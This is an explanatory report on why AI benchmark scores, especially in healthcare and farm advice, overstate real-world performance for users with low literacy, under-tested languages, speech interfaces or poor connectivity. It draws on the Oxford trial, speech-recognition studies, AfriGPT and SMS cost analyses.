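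The loss attributed to each step can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose Raman and colleagues had changed the conversation first, by letting a model discuss the doctor's full scenario over several turns, and the score had fallen only from 95% to 90%. Switching to patients' own words would then have lowered it to 64%. The back-and-forth would account for 5 points instead of 19, and the wording would account for 26 instead of 12. As Raman and colleagues point out, the two task assumptions total 31 points in either order.

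That total holds only if step 4 comes last. One could instead start by showing people the model's reply to the full scenario and asking them what was wrong with the patient. If 80% of them got it right, the outcome assumption would account for 15 points and the task assumptions for 46. The 80% is hypothetical. Nobody has run this experiment, so the even split between task and outcome could be partly due to the order of the steps.

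The last 30 points are what remains of the fall after the other two steps. They include cases where people rejected a correct suggestion, forgot it, listed only one illness when the model had offered several, or couldn't tell the right suggestion from the wrong ones. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account for general readers, calls this part of the fall "decision mediation" and describes it more narrowly, as a matter of whether patients follow what the model tells them.

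How to fix the problem depends on its cause. A better reply may not help if patients distrust machines, but if they are choosing almost blindly from a list that is two-thirds wrong, the developer can shorten the list. In the Oxford figures, 34.0% of the models' suggestions and 38.7% of the participants' were correct, which suggests that the difficulty of choosing is a large part of the cause.

Finally, this analysis uses one trial and only one of its two questions. Raman and colleagues offer the split as an illustration and say that the numbers won't necessarily generalise. The 12 points lost to lay wording and the 19 lost to conversation should not be subtracted from other benchmark scores.

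### Carrying a score to a new setting

Sometimes an evaluator can do better than a rough discount without running a new trial. If a model's accuracy depends on the type of case, and the evaluator knows how common each type is in the new setting, the expected accuracy there is a weighted average:

R_D = Σ_z P_D(z) R(z)

Here *z* is a type of case, P_D(z) is its share of cases in the new setting, and R(z) is the accuracy on cases of that type.

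Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when the user's message is complete and 50% of the time when it is partial. If 80% of a benchmark's messages are complete, the model scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%. In a clinic where only 30% are complete, the same model would be right 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62% of the time. To make this correction, the clinic only has to count its own complete and partial messages.

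Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a general theory, which they call *transportability*, of when such a correction is legitimate. In *External Validity* (2014), they imagine applying the result of a trial in Los Angeles to New York, where the ages of the population differ. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, one can average the age-specific effects, weighting them by New York's age distribution. This requires that, among people of the same age, no other difference between the cities affects the result.

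They also show that reweighting by the wrong variable can make a result less accurate. Suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age, that skill is only a rough sign of age and doesn't itself affect the outcome, and that the cities differ in skill but not in age. The original result would then apply to New York without adjustment, and reweighting it by skill would introduce an error. An evaluator who reweights by education runs the same risk if what matters is people's practice in describing symptoms.

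The formula fails in two ways. First, the benchmark may contain no cases of some type. If every message in the benchmark is complete, R(partial) is unknown and cannot be estimated by reweighting the scores. In the clinic above, accuracy could be anywhere from 27%, if the model gets every partial message wrong, to 97%, if it gets them all right. Benchmarks written by doctors have roughly this gap for messages that patients write themselves. Evaluators can fill it by collecting some real messages and scoring the model on them, and the Oxford team has published its conversations for others to use.

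The other is that R(z) itself changes. Suppose that people in the benchmark usually answered the model's follow-up questions, while people in the clinic have no time to. Accuracy on partial messages might then be 30% instead of 50%, and the clinic's real figure would be 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 30 = 48%. A little algebra separates the two sources of error, with the subscript B marking the benchmark:

R_D − R_B = Σ_z [P_D(z) − P_B(z)] R_B(z) + Σ_z P_D(z) [R_D(z) − R_B(z)]

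The first sum (−20 points here) is the effect of a different mix of cases, and the second (−14 points) is the effect of the same type of case turning out differently. Reweighting corrects only the first. Most of the change in step 4 of the Oxford split belongs in the second sum, because a model's score on a case and a person's score on the same case are different quantities, however the cases are weighted.

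In principle, one can move any difference from the second sum to the first by describing cases more finely, for instance by making "has time for follow-up questions" part of *z*. In practice, there are soon too few responses for each type of case. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 types, and the Oxford trial had 600 responses per group.

### Will stronger models close the gap?

The Oxford trial tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which were current in 2024 and are now several generations old. A better model might ask the right questions, as a doctor does, and give a clearer answer at the end. Bean and colleagues allow for this by describing their results as a lower bound, but they say it is unclear whether newer models' gains on medical benchmarks will carry over to users.

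Based on the split above, good questioning could recover much of the 31 points lost before the model answers, and a short, firm recommendation might recover some of the other 30. So the reply is worth taking seriously, and some of the evidence supports it.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, examined a report that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. That report's test made the model choose a letter from A to D and did not let it ask clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave 17 scenarios to five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both in that format and as messages in a patient's style. They conclude that the format caused the failures. This suggests that an artificial test can make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. The study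 scored the models' replies, not what a patient would have done next, so it bears only on the first part of the gap.

Trained users also seem to get much more out of a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on written cases, half of them with a language model. Those with the model picked the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. On one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Relying on a person to consult the model need not ruin the result if that person knows which details matter and can judge the reply. The cases were also hard enough that the model could help a lot, which may not have been true of the common illnesses in the Oxford trial.

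The Oxford trial shows that a model can do better in conversation without its users doing better afterwards. Command R+ mentioned a relevant illness in the largest share of conversations, but its users listed the fewest relevant illnesses. The differences are small and all three models were of the same generation, so this is weak evidence about how a much stronger model would do.

People may also like a model's advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a language model or with another person. They rated the model as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, and it gave more facts and reasons, but their final donations did not differ from those of people who had received no advice. The parallel with medical cases is loose because giving to charity has no correct answer.

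Evaluators can check whether current models ask good questions, but benchmarks mostly don't. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that exam-style cases skip the step of turning a vague complaint into a defined medical problem. It tests whether models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude ask key questions first and correct a patient's unsafe plan, with and without a short added instruction. If the instruction makes a large difference, whoever sets up the product can fix much of the problem.

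Scoring such skills is harder than scoring a diagnosis. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters applied a scale designed for doctors' communication to some of the longest Oxford conversations. When a model failed to respond, one rater interpreted this as a technical fault and the other as hostility.

Better models are reaching ordinary users. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*, reports OpenAI's statement that the free default model now performs about as well as its frontier models on the company's own health evaluations. This removes the worry that only paying customers would benefit, but scores of this kind failed to predict the Oxford results.

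Raman and colleagues answer the argument about stronger models by saying that high-stakes uses need proper evaluation however capable the model is. That is a good reason to test, but it isn't evidence that the gap will last. The available evidence is too thin to show whether it will. Repeating the Oxford design with a 2026 model would settle the question, but no such trial seems to have appeared yet.

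The closest comparison to the Oxford trial is a trial in China nearly five times as large. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 adults each read one of 48 short cases and made a first guess unaided, then revised it using either a search engine or DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. The first guess lets researchers measure how much each person improved, which the Oxford trial could not do. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

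The study's rules for including participants affect how widely its results apply. Participants needed a good record on an online survey platform and a personal credit score of at least 70. The researchers excluded anyone who answered "don't know" and anyone who finished in under six minutes with the model or under three with the search engine. These exclusions remove careless answers, but also people who gave up or were in a hurry, and the minimum time was longer for the group using the model.

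## What changes when users read little or speak languages the test left out?

Everyone in the Oxford trial could read and type English, but many intended users of AI services can't. Typing a question in English requires reading ability, familiarity with digital tools and knowledge of English. A person can have any one of these without the others, and each affects the result differently.

### Reading, digital skill and language

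Someone who can't write has to speak the question or ask another person to type it, so the model receives a transcript or a helper's version of the problem. If the answer is four paragraphs long, the helper may read out only part of it. People who can read a little also have trouble. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of over 800 farmers who used AI advice services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. A third said the information was not easy to understand, and farmers with less schooling were more likely to say so. The share is probably higher among farmers in general, because 30% of the respondents had a degree or similar qualification.

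A good reader who is new to digital tools may not know that a chatbot accepts follow-up questions, or that holding down a button records a message. Such a user then asks one short question and treats the first reply as final. People with digital skills can also have trouble understanding the content. The participants in *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (2026) were good with digital tools but struggled to interpret health information. Rewording can make up for some lack of digital skill. In *Helping the Helper* (2026), a language model reworded older adults' questions about technology, and readers with lower digital literacy gained more understanding from the new wording. However, nearly all those readers rated their own digital skills highly, so the result is weak evidence about beginners.

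Language also affects both the question and the answer. The question may be translated before it reaches the model, and the answer may be translated before it reaches the user. Even without translation, a model can handle a language well in one form and badly in another.

Hindi, for example, has its own script, but many people type it in Roman letters. Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Script Gap*, took 3,153 real WhatsApp messages about pregnancy and newborn babies and asked eight models to sort them into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information. About four in five of the Hindi messages were in Roman letters. The leading models scored 1 to 8 points lower on romanised messages on average, and the gap reached 24 points for some combinations of model and language. (The score combines missed cases and false alarms.)

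The models recognised nearly the same share of emergencies in both scripts, 66.8% in native script and 65.4% in Roman letters. But they classified 25.2% of romanised non-emergencies as too vague to judge, compared with 12.8% in native script. One such romanised message asked what to do and avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. If a nurse reads these messages, the harm is mainly extra work and delay, but a service without a nurse may leave them unanswered.

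People who type in Roman letters might also ask different questions, which could explain the gap. To check, Khullar and colleagues translated 453 English prompts into both native and Roman script, and the romanised versions still scored 5.4 points lower on average. Converting the real romanised messages into native script recovered most of the loss. A service can therefore fix much of this problem by converting messages, but only if someone has tested it on the script its users type in.

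### A spoken question, step by step

Speech lets people avoid typing, but it adds more places for a question to go wrong. The five services that Collis and colleagues describe were part of the AIEP Initiative, a programme funded by the Gates Foundation to build AI farm advice. In their example, a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, telephones a service and asks in Swahili when to plant. Her question goes through six steps:

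1. *Recording.* The phone picks up her voice, along with any wind, machinery or other people talking.
2. *Speech recognition.* A model turns the sound into Swahili text.
3. *Translation.* Another model turns the text into English, because most of the services do their reasoning in English.
4. *Retrieval.* The service identifies the crop, fetches a weather forecast and searches a collection of farming guides.
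5. *Answer.* A language model writes a reply based on what the search found.
6. *Speech output.* The service translates the reply into Swahili and reads it aloud. Since she can't skim a phone call, the reply has to be short.

An early mistake can pass through every later step. In one Hindi case, speech recognition transcribed a farmer's pronunciation of "mushroom" as a similar-sounding word, which the translation model turned into "mosquitoes", so the system searched for the wrong thing. The Hindi word for paddy also caused errors because it has more than one spelling in Roman letters, and two of the best translation systems translated some of them as "money".

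Suppose that speech recognition preserves the meaning of 85% of questions, translation preserves 90%, and the answering model is right 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, the share of requests that survive is

0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.69

On a benchmark of clean English text, the model would score 90%. If only about 77% of users' questions reach it intact, the total falls to about 69%. A model that answered every intact question correctly would raise the total only to about 77%, unless it could also guess what the garbled questions meant. If retrieval, translation of the reply and speech output each work 95% of the time, the total falls from 69% to 59%.

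But failures are rarely independent. A noisy recording may cause both recognition and translation to fail. When failures overlap like this, fewer requests fail overall. With the three rates above, 85% of requests would succeed if the failures overlapped as much as possible, and 65% if they never overlapped.

Those limits apply only if the rates come from the working system. A step can do well on clean input and much worse on the previous step's output. Three of the AIEP partners found this with Gikuyu, a Kenyan language. They collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers, checked 76 hours of it, and trained the best Gikuyu speech recogniser available at the time. It performed very well when tested alone, but the results were substantially poorer once they added translation. A possible cause is the marks Gikuyu uses over some vowels. Speech models wrote these marks inconsistently,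 and the translation models gave very different translations depending on which marks were in the text.

The AIEP teams also tested language models on 114 English questions that agronomists had checked. Agronomists rated the answers very highly, and their ratings showed no statistically significant differences between the models. But this test started at step 5, with a clear question in English, so it could not have revealed the mushroom error or the Gikuyu problem.

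Speech also adds delay because a spoken request needs at least four calls to models. The teams struggled to keep delays below five seconds. One team cut its average delay by a factor of 25, to just under ten seconds, partly by using computers in the same country and sending smaller audio files.

### Errors in real recordings

The standard measure of speech recognition is the word error rate. It compares a transcript with one made by a person:

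WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words, and N the number of words in the person's transcript. The rate can exceed 100% if the system adds enough words.

Digital Green, a non-profit that runs the advice service FarmerChat, has published two studies of its users' recordings. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi, 2026) tested up to ten speech recognition systems on 10,934 recordings. *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems and looked more closely at noise and background voices. *AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026) studied mixed-language speech using YouTube videos and podcasts in which African speakers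 switch between languages, often within a sentence.

| Recordings | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Farm questions in Hindi, best system | 16.2% | Chandrashekar and colleagues |
| Farm questions in Telugu, best system | 33.2% | Chandrashekar and colleagues |
| Farm questions in Odia, best system | 35.1% | Chandrashekar and colleagues |
| Farm questions in all three languages, one speaker | 32–37% | Singh and colleagues |
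| Farm questions in all three languages, several speakers | 51–83% | Singh and colleagues |
| Mixed-language speech, average over 12 languages, best system | 35.9% | Ashungafac and colleagues |

The rows aren't directly comparable because Singh and colleagues counted only the farmer's own words as correct. A system that also transcribed a neighbour's remarks scored worse, and about one recording in five had more than one speaker, often a relative or farm adviser helping with the app.

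The best system in one language can be a poor choice in another. Google's speech recogniser had the lowest error rate in Hindi, but its error rate in Odia was 70.7%. In the African recordings, a system that nominally supports over 1,600 languages had an error rate of 85% in Luganda, compared with 44% for the best system. The best system overall was Sahara, made for African speech by Intron, which also created the benchmark. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because every system was told the main language of each recording.

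None of these figures isolates the effect of dialect. The Hindi recordings come from Bihar and include local varieties of speech, but the study doesn't compare them with standard Hindi.

A farmer's question can still be understood when the word error rate is high. Singh and colleagues used a language model to judge whether one system's transcripts kept the farmer's meaning. The meaning survived fully in 83% of the quietest recordings and 78% of the noisiest, and was lost entirely in 6% and 10%. In the rest, it survived partly. Nobody has checked the model's judgements by hand, but they suggest that listeners and language models can often understand a question despite a wrong word.

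Some words matter far more than others, though. Common mistakes in Hindi turned "fertiliser" into "food" and "seed" into "in-between". Chandrashekar and colleagues therefore gave farming words up to four times the weight of ordinary ones. Google's system ranked first in Hindi on plain word errors but fifth on the weighted measure. A buyer who looked only at the plain error rate could choose a system that is worse at recognising farming terms such as crop names.

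Farmers may have no way to notice such a mistake. When Singh and colleagues examined FarmerChat, no step checked whether a transcript made sense before the advice model answered it. The model would write a fluent answer to whatever question it received.

Separating the farmer's voice from the others cut one speech recognition system's word error rate on recordings with several speakers from 82.5% to about 48%. Removing background noise was less reliable. On the noisiest recordings, it clearly helped one system but made two others worse. In a small pilot, a judge compared advice based on cleaned and uncleaned recordings, and the better transcripts did not change which advice the judge preferred. Word error rate is therefore a proxy for the quality of the advice, and evaluators still have to check the advice itself.

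The human transcripts can be wrong too. In 47 of 157 recordings with several speakers, the reference transcript included words from someone other than the farmer, so a system would have earned credit for transcribing the wrong person's speech.

### Interfaces with little or no text

In the 2000s, ICT4D researchers Indrani Medhi, Toyama and colleagues at Microsoft Research India replaced written menus with drawings and recorded speech. People who couldn't read could use these interfaces but mostly failed with the text versions. In 2009, Neil Patel and colleagues compared spoken commands with key presses in a telephone service for farmers in Gujarat. The farmers completed more tasks with key presses, and the advantage was particularly clear among those with little schooling.

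A recorded menu with numbered keys avoids speech recognition errors, but it can't answer a question that isn't in the menu. *Kissan-Dost* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that earlier voice systems improved access but usually offered only fixed information. A language model can take open-ended questions, but it needs the longer chain of steps described above.

Kissan-Dost is a WhatsApp service in Pakistan that combines readings from soil sensors with advice in text or speech. Five participants had a dashboard of readings for 15 days, then the chatbot for 15 days. They had largely stopped using the dashboard by the second week but used the chatbot almost daily. Because there were only five participants and all of them used the dashboard first, this is only weak evidence that conversation suits them better. The service answered over 90% of 99 test questions correctly, as graded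 by a panel of language models, but none of its performance tests measured speech recognition.

Its translation tests show that a general claim of language support can mislead. On an automatic metric from 0 to 1, Meta's Llama 3.3 scored 0.808 for Urdu, Pakistan's national language, and 0 for Punjabi, which 73% of people in rural Punjab speak.

The AIEP teams found that no single interface suited everyone. Digital Green moved from the messaging service Telegram to its own app because many rural users found pictures, videos and lists they could tap easier to use than typing or recording a question. Telephone lines were still essential for reaching many women and older farmers, whom a test of the app alone would miss.

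### Can a model act like someone who reads little?

Recruiting people with low literacy takes time, so some researchers ask a language model to imitate them. *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests models that explain hospital discharge instructions, describes a patient who misreads dosing intervals and nods to hide confusion. *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models* (2026) uses medical questions reworded in a simple, slightly vague style and requires each to remain answerable. This requirement makes scoring possible but removes a main problem in the Oxford trial, where people left out details the model needed.

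Panda (2026), in *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation*, tested whether such instructions change a model's ability. He gave Claude 4.6 Sonnet a 53-question test of chart reading and told it to act as a person with low, medium or high skill. The low-skill instructions described someone who rarely sees charts, struggles with most kinds and doesn't know what "correlation" means.

The model scored 75% whether it played a low-skill or a high-skill reader, and 69% with no role. Real people averaged about 65%. Panda defined low skill as roughly the bottom sixth of human test takers, who got at most about half the questions right, so the model scored far too high in the low-skill role. When it received descriptions of the charts instead of images, every version scored 97% or 98%. The questions on which the low- and high-skill versions differed were also unrelated to those that separate weaker human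 readers from stronger ones.

This was one model on one test, and reading a chart differs from reading a sentence. But a larger study found the same problem with ordinary text. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared models with Norwegian pupils aged about 8 to 11 on reading comprehension. The pupils got 69% of the questions right, while six models told to answer like a typical pupil of 10 or 11 got 96% to 99%. More capable models tended to be less realistic.

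Balog and Bakken got closer to the pupils' results by limiting how many statements from the text the model could keep before it answered. This suggests that evaluators have to restrict what the model can do, not just describe a weak reader to it. Their method still needs testing with adults, because an adult who reads little may know far more about crops or childbirth than a child.

Both studies suggest that the tests are too optimistic, as did the comparisons of simulated and real customers. When an assistant successfully explains a prescription to a simulated patient, that patient may have understood it from the start.

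### Whose facts and languages the benchmarks contain

A service could transcribe every word correctly and still lack the local knowledge to answer. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, examined SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. All are in English, and each needs a single answer that written sources can confirm. Encyclopaedias are the main source for 72.8% of the questions.

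Only 362 of SimpleQA's questions, or 8.4%, concern the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Even that share overstates the benchmark's coverage, because 117 of these questions ask when Colombian towns were founded, and all 117 come from one contributor. Without the questions about Colombia, the share is 5.4%. A high score on SimpleQA is good evidence that a model can recall obscure written facts, but weak evidence that it can answer questions such as when to plant beans in Embu.

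Zahra and colleagues also sampled 600 conversations from a public collection linked to Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. English accounted for 76.3% of the conversations, compared with an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. The collection dates from 2023, so the mix may have changed since.

These counts are more reliable than the study's overall scores for cultural bias, because two raters disagreed badly on parts of the scoring, including whether a question leaves out the Global South or presents it through a colonial lens.

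A translated benchmark keeps the subject matter of the original. Zahra and colleagues cite earlier work that found 84.9% of the geography questions in Global MMLU, a multilingual exam benchmark, were about North America or Europe. Model rankings also changed when researchers looked only at questions that depend on cultural knowledge.

Safety tests have similar gaps. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare knowledge, cites evidence that in low-resource languages, models are more likely to produce unsafe content and less likely to follow instructions. MLCommons, an industry consortium, launched its AILuminate safety benchmark in English in 2024 and added French in 2025.

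In 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes, published a joint test, led by Singapore, of two models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, and the gap varied by type of harm. Automated graders sometimes disagreed with human reviewers, so a fluent speaker may need to check safety scores in less-tested languages.

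How a service works determines which language's test score matters. A farm-advice line that translates every question into English relies largely on the model's English safeguards. But it also relies on translation and speech output to convey warnings accurately, and an English safety test would not detect the error if either one dropped the "not" from an instruction about pesticide.

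## What changes when the connection is slow, costly or absent?

A farm-advice line can translate only the questions that reach it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion do not. The share of people online is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries. Cost is part of the reason. In the least developed countries, the median price of a basic mobile data package is 6.1% of average national income per person, compared with 1.2% worldwide and a common affordability target of 2%. The package takes a larger share of income from people who earn less than the average.

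### Coverage, devices and money

People may be offline because they lack a signal, a suitable device or money for data. Worldwide, lack of signal is now the least common of these reasons. ITU estimates that 97% of people are within reach of at least a 3G network. *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025), from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, reports that 4% of people live outside the range of mobile broadband and another 38% live within range but don't use it. According to BusinessDay's *Rising smartphone costs in developing nations identified as a major barrier*, which covers the same research, that 38% is 3.1 billion people, about 2 billion of whom have no device that can go online.

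Kornaraki (2026), in *Στα 4,8 δισ. οι χρήστες mobile internet*, reports more recent industry figures from GSMA: 4.8 billion people use mobile internet and about 3.4 billion do not. The number of non-users is far higher than ITU's 2 billion, probably because GSMA counts only people who use mobile internet on their own device as users, while ITU counts anyone who uses the internet at all. Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa* reports that 92% of people in Africa live within range of mobile broadband but only 28% use it on their own device.

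Some countries also have weaker networks than world averages suggest. In Sierra Leone, 93% of people had 2G coverage in 2022, but 2G is an old standard that carries calls and texts and very little data. The faster 3G and 4G networks covered 83% and 50% of people, according to *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?* (2023).

The right remedy depends on why someone lacks good internet access. An app that uses less data helps someone who has a smartphone and little money, but does nothing for someone with a basic phone. Many people also have service only some of the time. *Teacher Professional Development on WhatsApp and LLMs* (Cannanure et al., 2026) describes teachers in Cameroon who rely on prepaid data and face frequent interruptions. A tester who recruits whoever is online that day will tend to miss the people with the worst connections.

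### How a weak connection changes the system under test

A benchmark program can resend a failed request and score the reply it eventually gets, but a phone app gives up after a set time (a timeout), and the user gets an error message or nothing.

Timeouts can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A answers immediately and is right 60% of the time, while model B asks four questions first and is right 75% of the time. B scores 15 points higher on a benchmark. But suppose each exchange has a 90% chance of getting through, and a failed exchange ends the conversation. A needs one exchange, so it gives a right answer 0.90 × 60% = 54% of the time. B needs five, so it gives a right answer only 0.90⁵ × 75% ≈ 44% of the time. Good questioning might recover much of the accuracy lost in the Oxford trial, but it helps less when the connection keeps dropping.

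A request can also succeed even though it times out. If a farmer's order for a bag of fertiliser goes through but the confirmation never arrives, the farmer may order again and receive two bags.

Uploads are a particular problem for services that accept pictures or recordings. A 3-megabyte photo of a diseased leaf takes four minutes to send at 100 kilobits a second. The farmer may give up, or the app may shrink the photo first, in which case the model gets a blurrier leaf than the ones in its test. (Slow uploads also held up an eye-screening system in Thai clinics.)

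Conversation history can go missing too. Many language models keep nothing between requests, so the software has to resend the earlier messages each time. If it trims them to save data, or starts a new session when the phone reconnects, the model may receive "how much should I give her?" without the earlier message saying that the child is two.

An app that works offline often answers from documents stored on the phone, some of which go out of date faster than others. A first-aid manual may be good for years, but yesterday's market price could already mislead a farmer. If a health ministry changes the dose of a drug after the phone last updated, the app can retrieve the right page, summarise it faithfully and still give the wrong dose. A benchmark with a fixed set of documents would mark that answer correct.

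### A smaller model on the phone

Developers can also avoid the network by running the model on the phone, but this usually means using a different model. The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters (the values it learned in training) multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one. A model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each needs 16 gigabytes. *Quantisation* rounds the parameters so that each takes fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model needs 4 gigabytes, which is still more than a cheap phone can spare. A model with 1 billion parameters at 4 bits needs half a gigabyte.

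Using fewer parameters and rounding them can each reduce accuracy, and the original model's score reflects neither loss. Models learn from much less Gikuyu than English, so they could also lose more accuracy in Gikuyu, and an average can hide this. If a test is three-quarters English, and the phone version loses 2 points in English and 15 in the other languages, the overall score falls by only about 5 points. Evaluators therefore need to test the exact version that will be on the phone, separately in each language.

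Some apps use the large model when there is a signal and the small one when there isn't. Expected accuracy is again a weighted average, this time of the two models' scores, and the weights are the shares of questions each model answers. If the large model is right 90% of the time, the small one 65%, and people ask 60% of their questions online, the result is 80%. The share of questions asked online can differ a lot from the share of hours with a signal. A health worker might have a good connection at the clinic and none on home visits, where she has nobody to consult and most needs the app.

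The phone also has to be good enough to run the small model, and the GSMA warned in September 2026 that the cost of smartphone components was soaring.

### AfriGPT, a chatbot by text message

Another approach is to keep the large model in a data centre and send its answers by text message (SMS). The mobile operator Africell does this with a service called AfriGPT. Joseph Levine, an Oxford economist who studies the service, writes in *Millions of People Are Using LLMs Who Have Never Googled Anything* that he first saw it on a billboard in The Gambia in 2023. It also operates in Sierra Leone and, according to *Africell Angola Launches AfriGPT, the Country's First AI Service* (Wolfenden, 2025), has launched in Angola. Africell says the service connects users to ChatGPT and needs only a basic phone and a 2G signal.

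An evaluation of ChatGPT on a computer would still be a poor guide to AfriGPT, even with the same model behind both. Levine explains that AfriGPT limits each question and each answer to 160 characters and keeps no memory of earlier messages. If someone mentions a symptom late, as some participants in the Oxford trial did, AfriGPT treats it as a new question. The user therefore has to fit the whole case into one message and know beforehand which details matter.

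The price also affects how people use the service. Unlimited messages cost $0.03 for a day or $0.44 for a month. Levine finds many people who buy a single day every few months and use the service heavily that day, which suggests they can't afford more. So someone who asks about a child's fever on Monday may be unable to ask what to do on Wednesday if the fever hasn't gone down. An evaluator who saw only the usage log might conclude that the person had lost interest, or that the first answer had solved the problem.

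The Oxford Internet Institute, where the research project is based, counts over 6,000 interactions a day in Sierra Leone. These are messages, and some people send many in a day, so the number of users could be far smaller. The project plans to compare how people use AfriGPT, ChatGPT and Claude, and then run randomised trials of its effects on learning and access to information. Levine says that, to protect privacy, the first analyses will not link messages from the same person. That is sensible, but it will make it hard to see how often people had to rephrase a question before they got a useful answer.

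Forum News Sierra Leone's *Africell and Oxford to study impact of AI tools in Africa* (2026) dates the project's announcement to 27 January. About a week later, Media Matters for Women, which works with the Oxford team, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) that it had added AfriGPT to its digital-skills classes in Sierra Leone. There seem to be no published results yet on how accurate AfriGPT's answers are or what users do with them. Africell mentions "striking patterns" in a survey from April 2025 but gives no figures.

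### An answer that needs eight messages

Suppose a mother texts that her two-year-old has diarrhoea and sunken eyes and won't drink. A chatbot writes a reply of 1,200 characters, a normal length on a computer. At 160 characters per text message, the reply takes eight messages. The first expresses sympathy and explains that diarrhoea is common in small children. The next two cover causes, and the three after that cover fluids and food. The seventh says that a child with sunken eyes who won't drink needs a clinic immediately, and the eighth recommends washing hands.

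A doctor grading this reply on a screen could give it full marks because it contains all the right advice. But AfriGPT's limit allows only one message. If software cut the reply at 160 characters, the mother would receive only the first 13%, which includes none of the most important part.

A service without that limit could send all eight messages, but some might not arrive. If each message has a 95% chance of arriving and the service sends each one only after the last has got through, the seventh arrives 0.95⁷ ≈ 70% of the time. Moving the urgent advice to the first message raises its chance of arriving to 95%. If the service sends all eight at once and failures are independent, the seventh is as likely to arrive as the first, but the complete set arrives only 66% of the time. The mother also has to read as far as the seventh message. Splitting the advice can also be dangerous if one message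 ends with "give her the tablets" and the next begins with "only if a nurse has seen her".

The urgent part fits in one message of 144 characters: "Take her to a clinic now. Sunken eyes and not drinking are danger signs. On the way, offer small sips of rehydration salts mixed in clean water." A model can probably write such a message if the developer asks for one, but it is a different answer from the one the doctor graded. Evaluators can therefore grade what the user would have after one message, then after two, and so on.

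The limit is tighter in some languages. A text message holds 140 bytes, enough for 160 characters from a standard set. A single letter outside that set usually makes the phone use two bytes for every character, which lowers the limit to 70 characters. Krio, the most widely spoken language in Sierra Leone, uses such letters (ɛ and ɔ), so 1,200 characters in standard Krio spelling would need 18 messages.

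Long replies are also expensive. The Center for Global Development's *SMS Charges May Be Inhibiting the Use of AI* collected the prices that organisations pay operators and messaging platforms to send texts. For the median phone without internet, 100 messages cost $5.33, so an eight-message answer would cost about 43 cents, nearly as much as a month of AfriGPT. Prices ranged from $0.08 per 100 messages in Ghana to $44.75 in Pakistan. Africell runs its own network and can set a special price for its chatbot, but an independent developer has to pay what the operators charge. Some entrepreneurs told the Center that they had shelved services for farmers and pregnant women because of the cost.

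The same analysis estimates that text-message charges would make up 98% of the cost of such a service, even with a frontier model, GPT-5. A developer on a tight budget would save almost nothing by choosing a weaker model, but sending one message instead of eight could save seven-eighths of the text charges. Answers delivered by text are therefore likely to be short even as models get cheaper.

Services can at least measure whether messages arrive. PROMPTS, a text service that had reached 4.4 million mothers in four African countries by November 2026, tracks the share of its messages that are delivered and the share of incoming questions that it resolves (Williams, 2026, *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers*). A low delivery rate is a clear warning, though delivered messages may still go unread. Ordinary phone calls avoid the character limit. *Viamo launches offline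 AI assistant for basic phones* (Okeke, 2025) describes an assistant that listens and replies aloud on a basic phone, although this brings back the risk of speech recognition errors.

### When a chatbot suits a poor connection better than the web

A weak connection can also make a chatbot the better option, because the alternative may need far more data. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren et al., 2025) studied 529 teachers in Sierra Leone who sent 40,350 questions to a WhatsApp chatbot over 17 months. The chatbot's developers chose WhatsApp because it works better on a poor network than a website, which needs a steadier connection, or a separate app, which people would have to download.

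The researchers searched for a sample of the teachers' questions on the Sierra Leonean version of Google, using an internet address in Freetown and software that imitated a cheap phone common in the region. They then measured how much data the results took to load. The average web page used 2,499 kilobytes, about 3,100 times as much as the average chatbot answer, which used 0.80. At 100 kilobits a second, the page would take over three minutes to load and the answer less than a tenth of a second.

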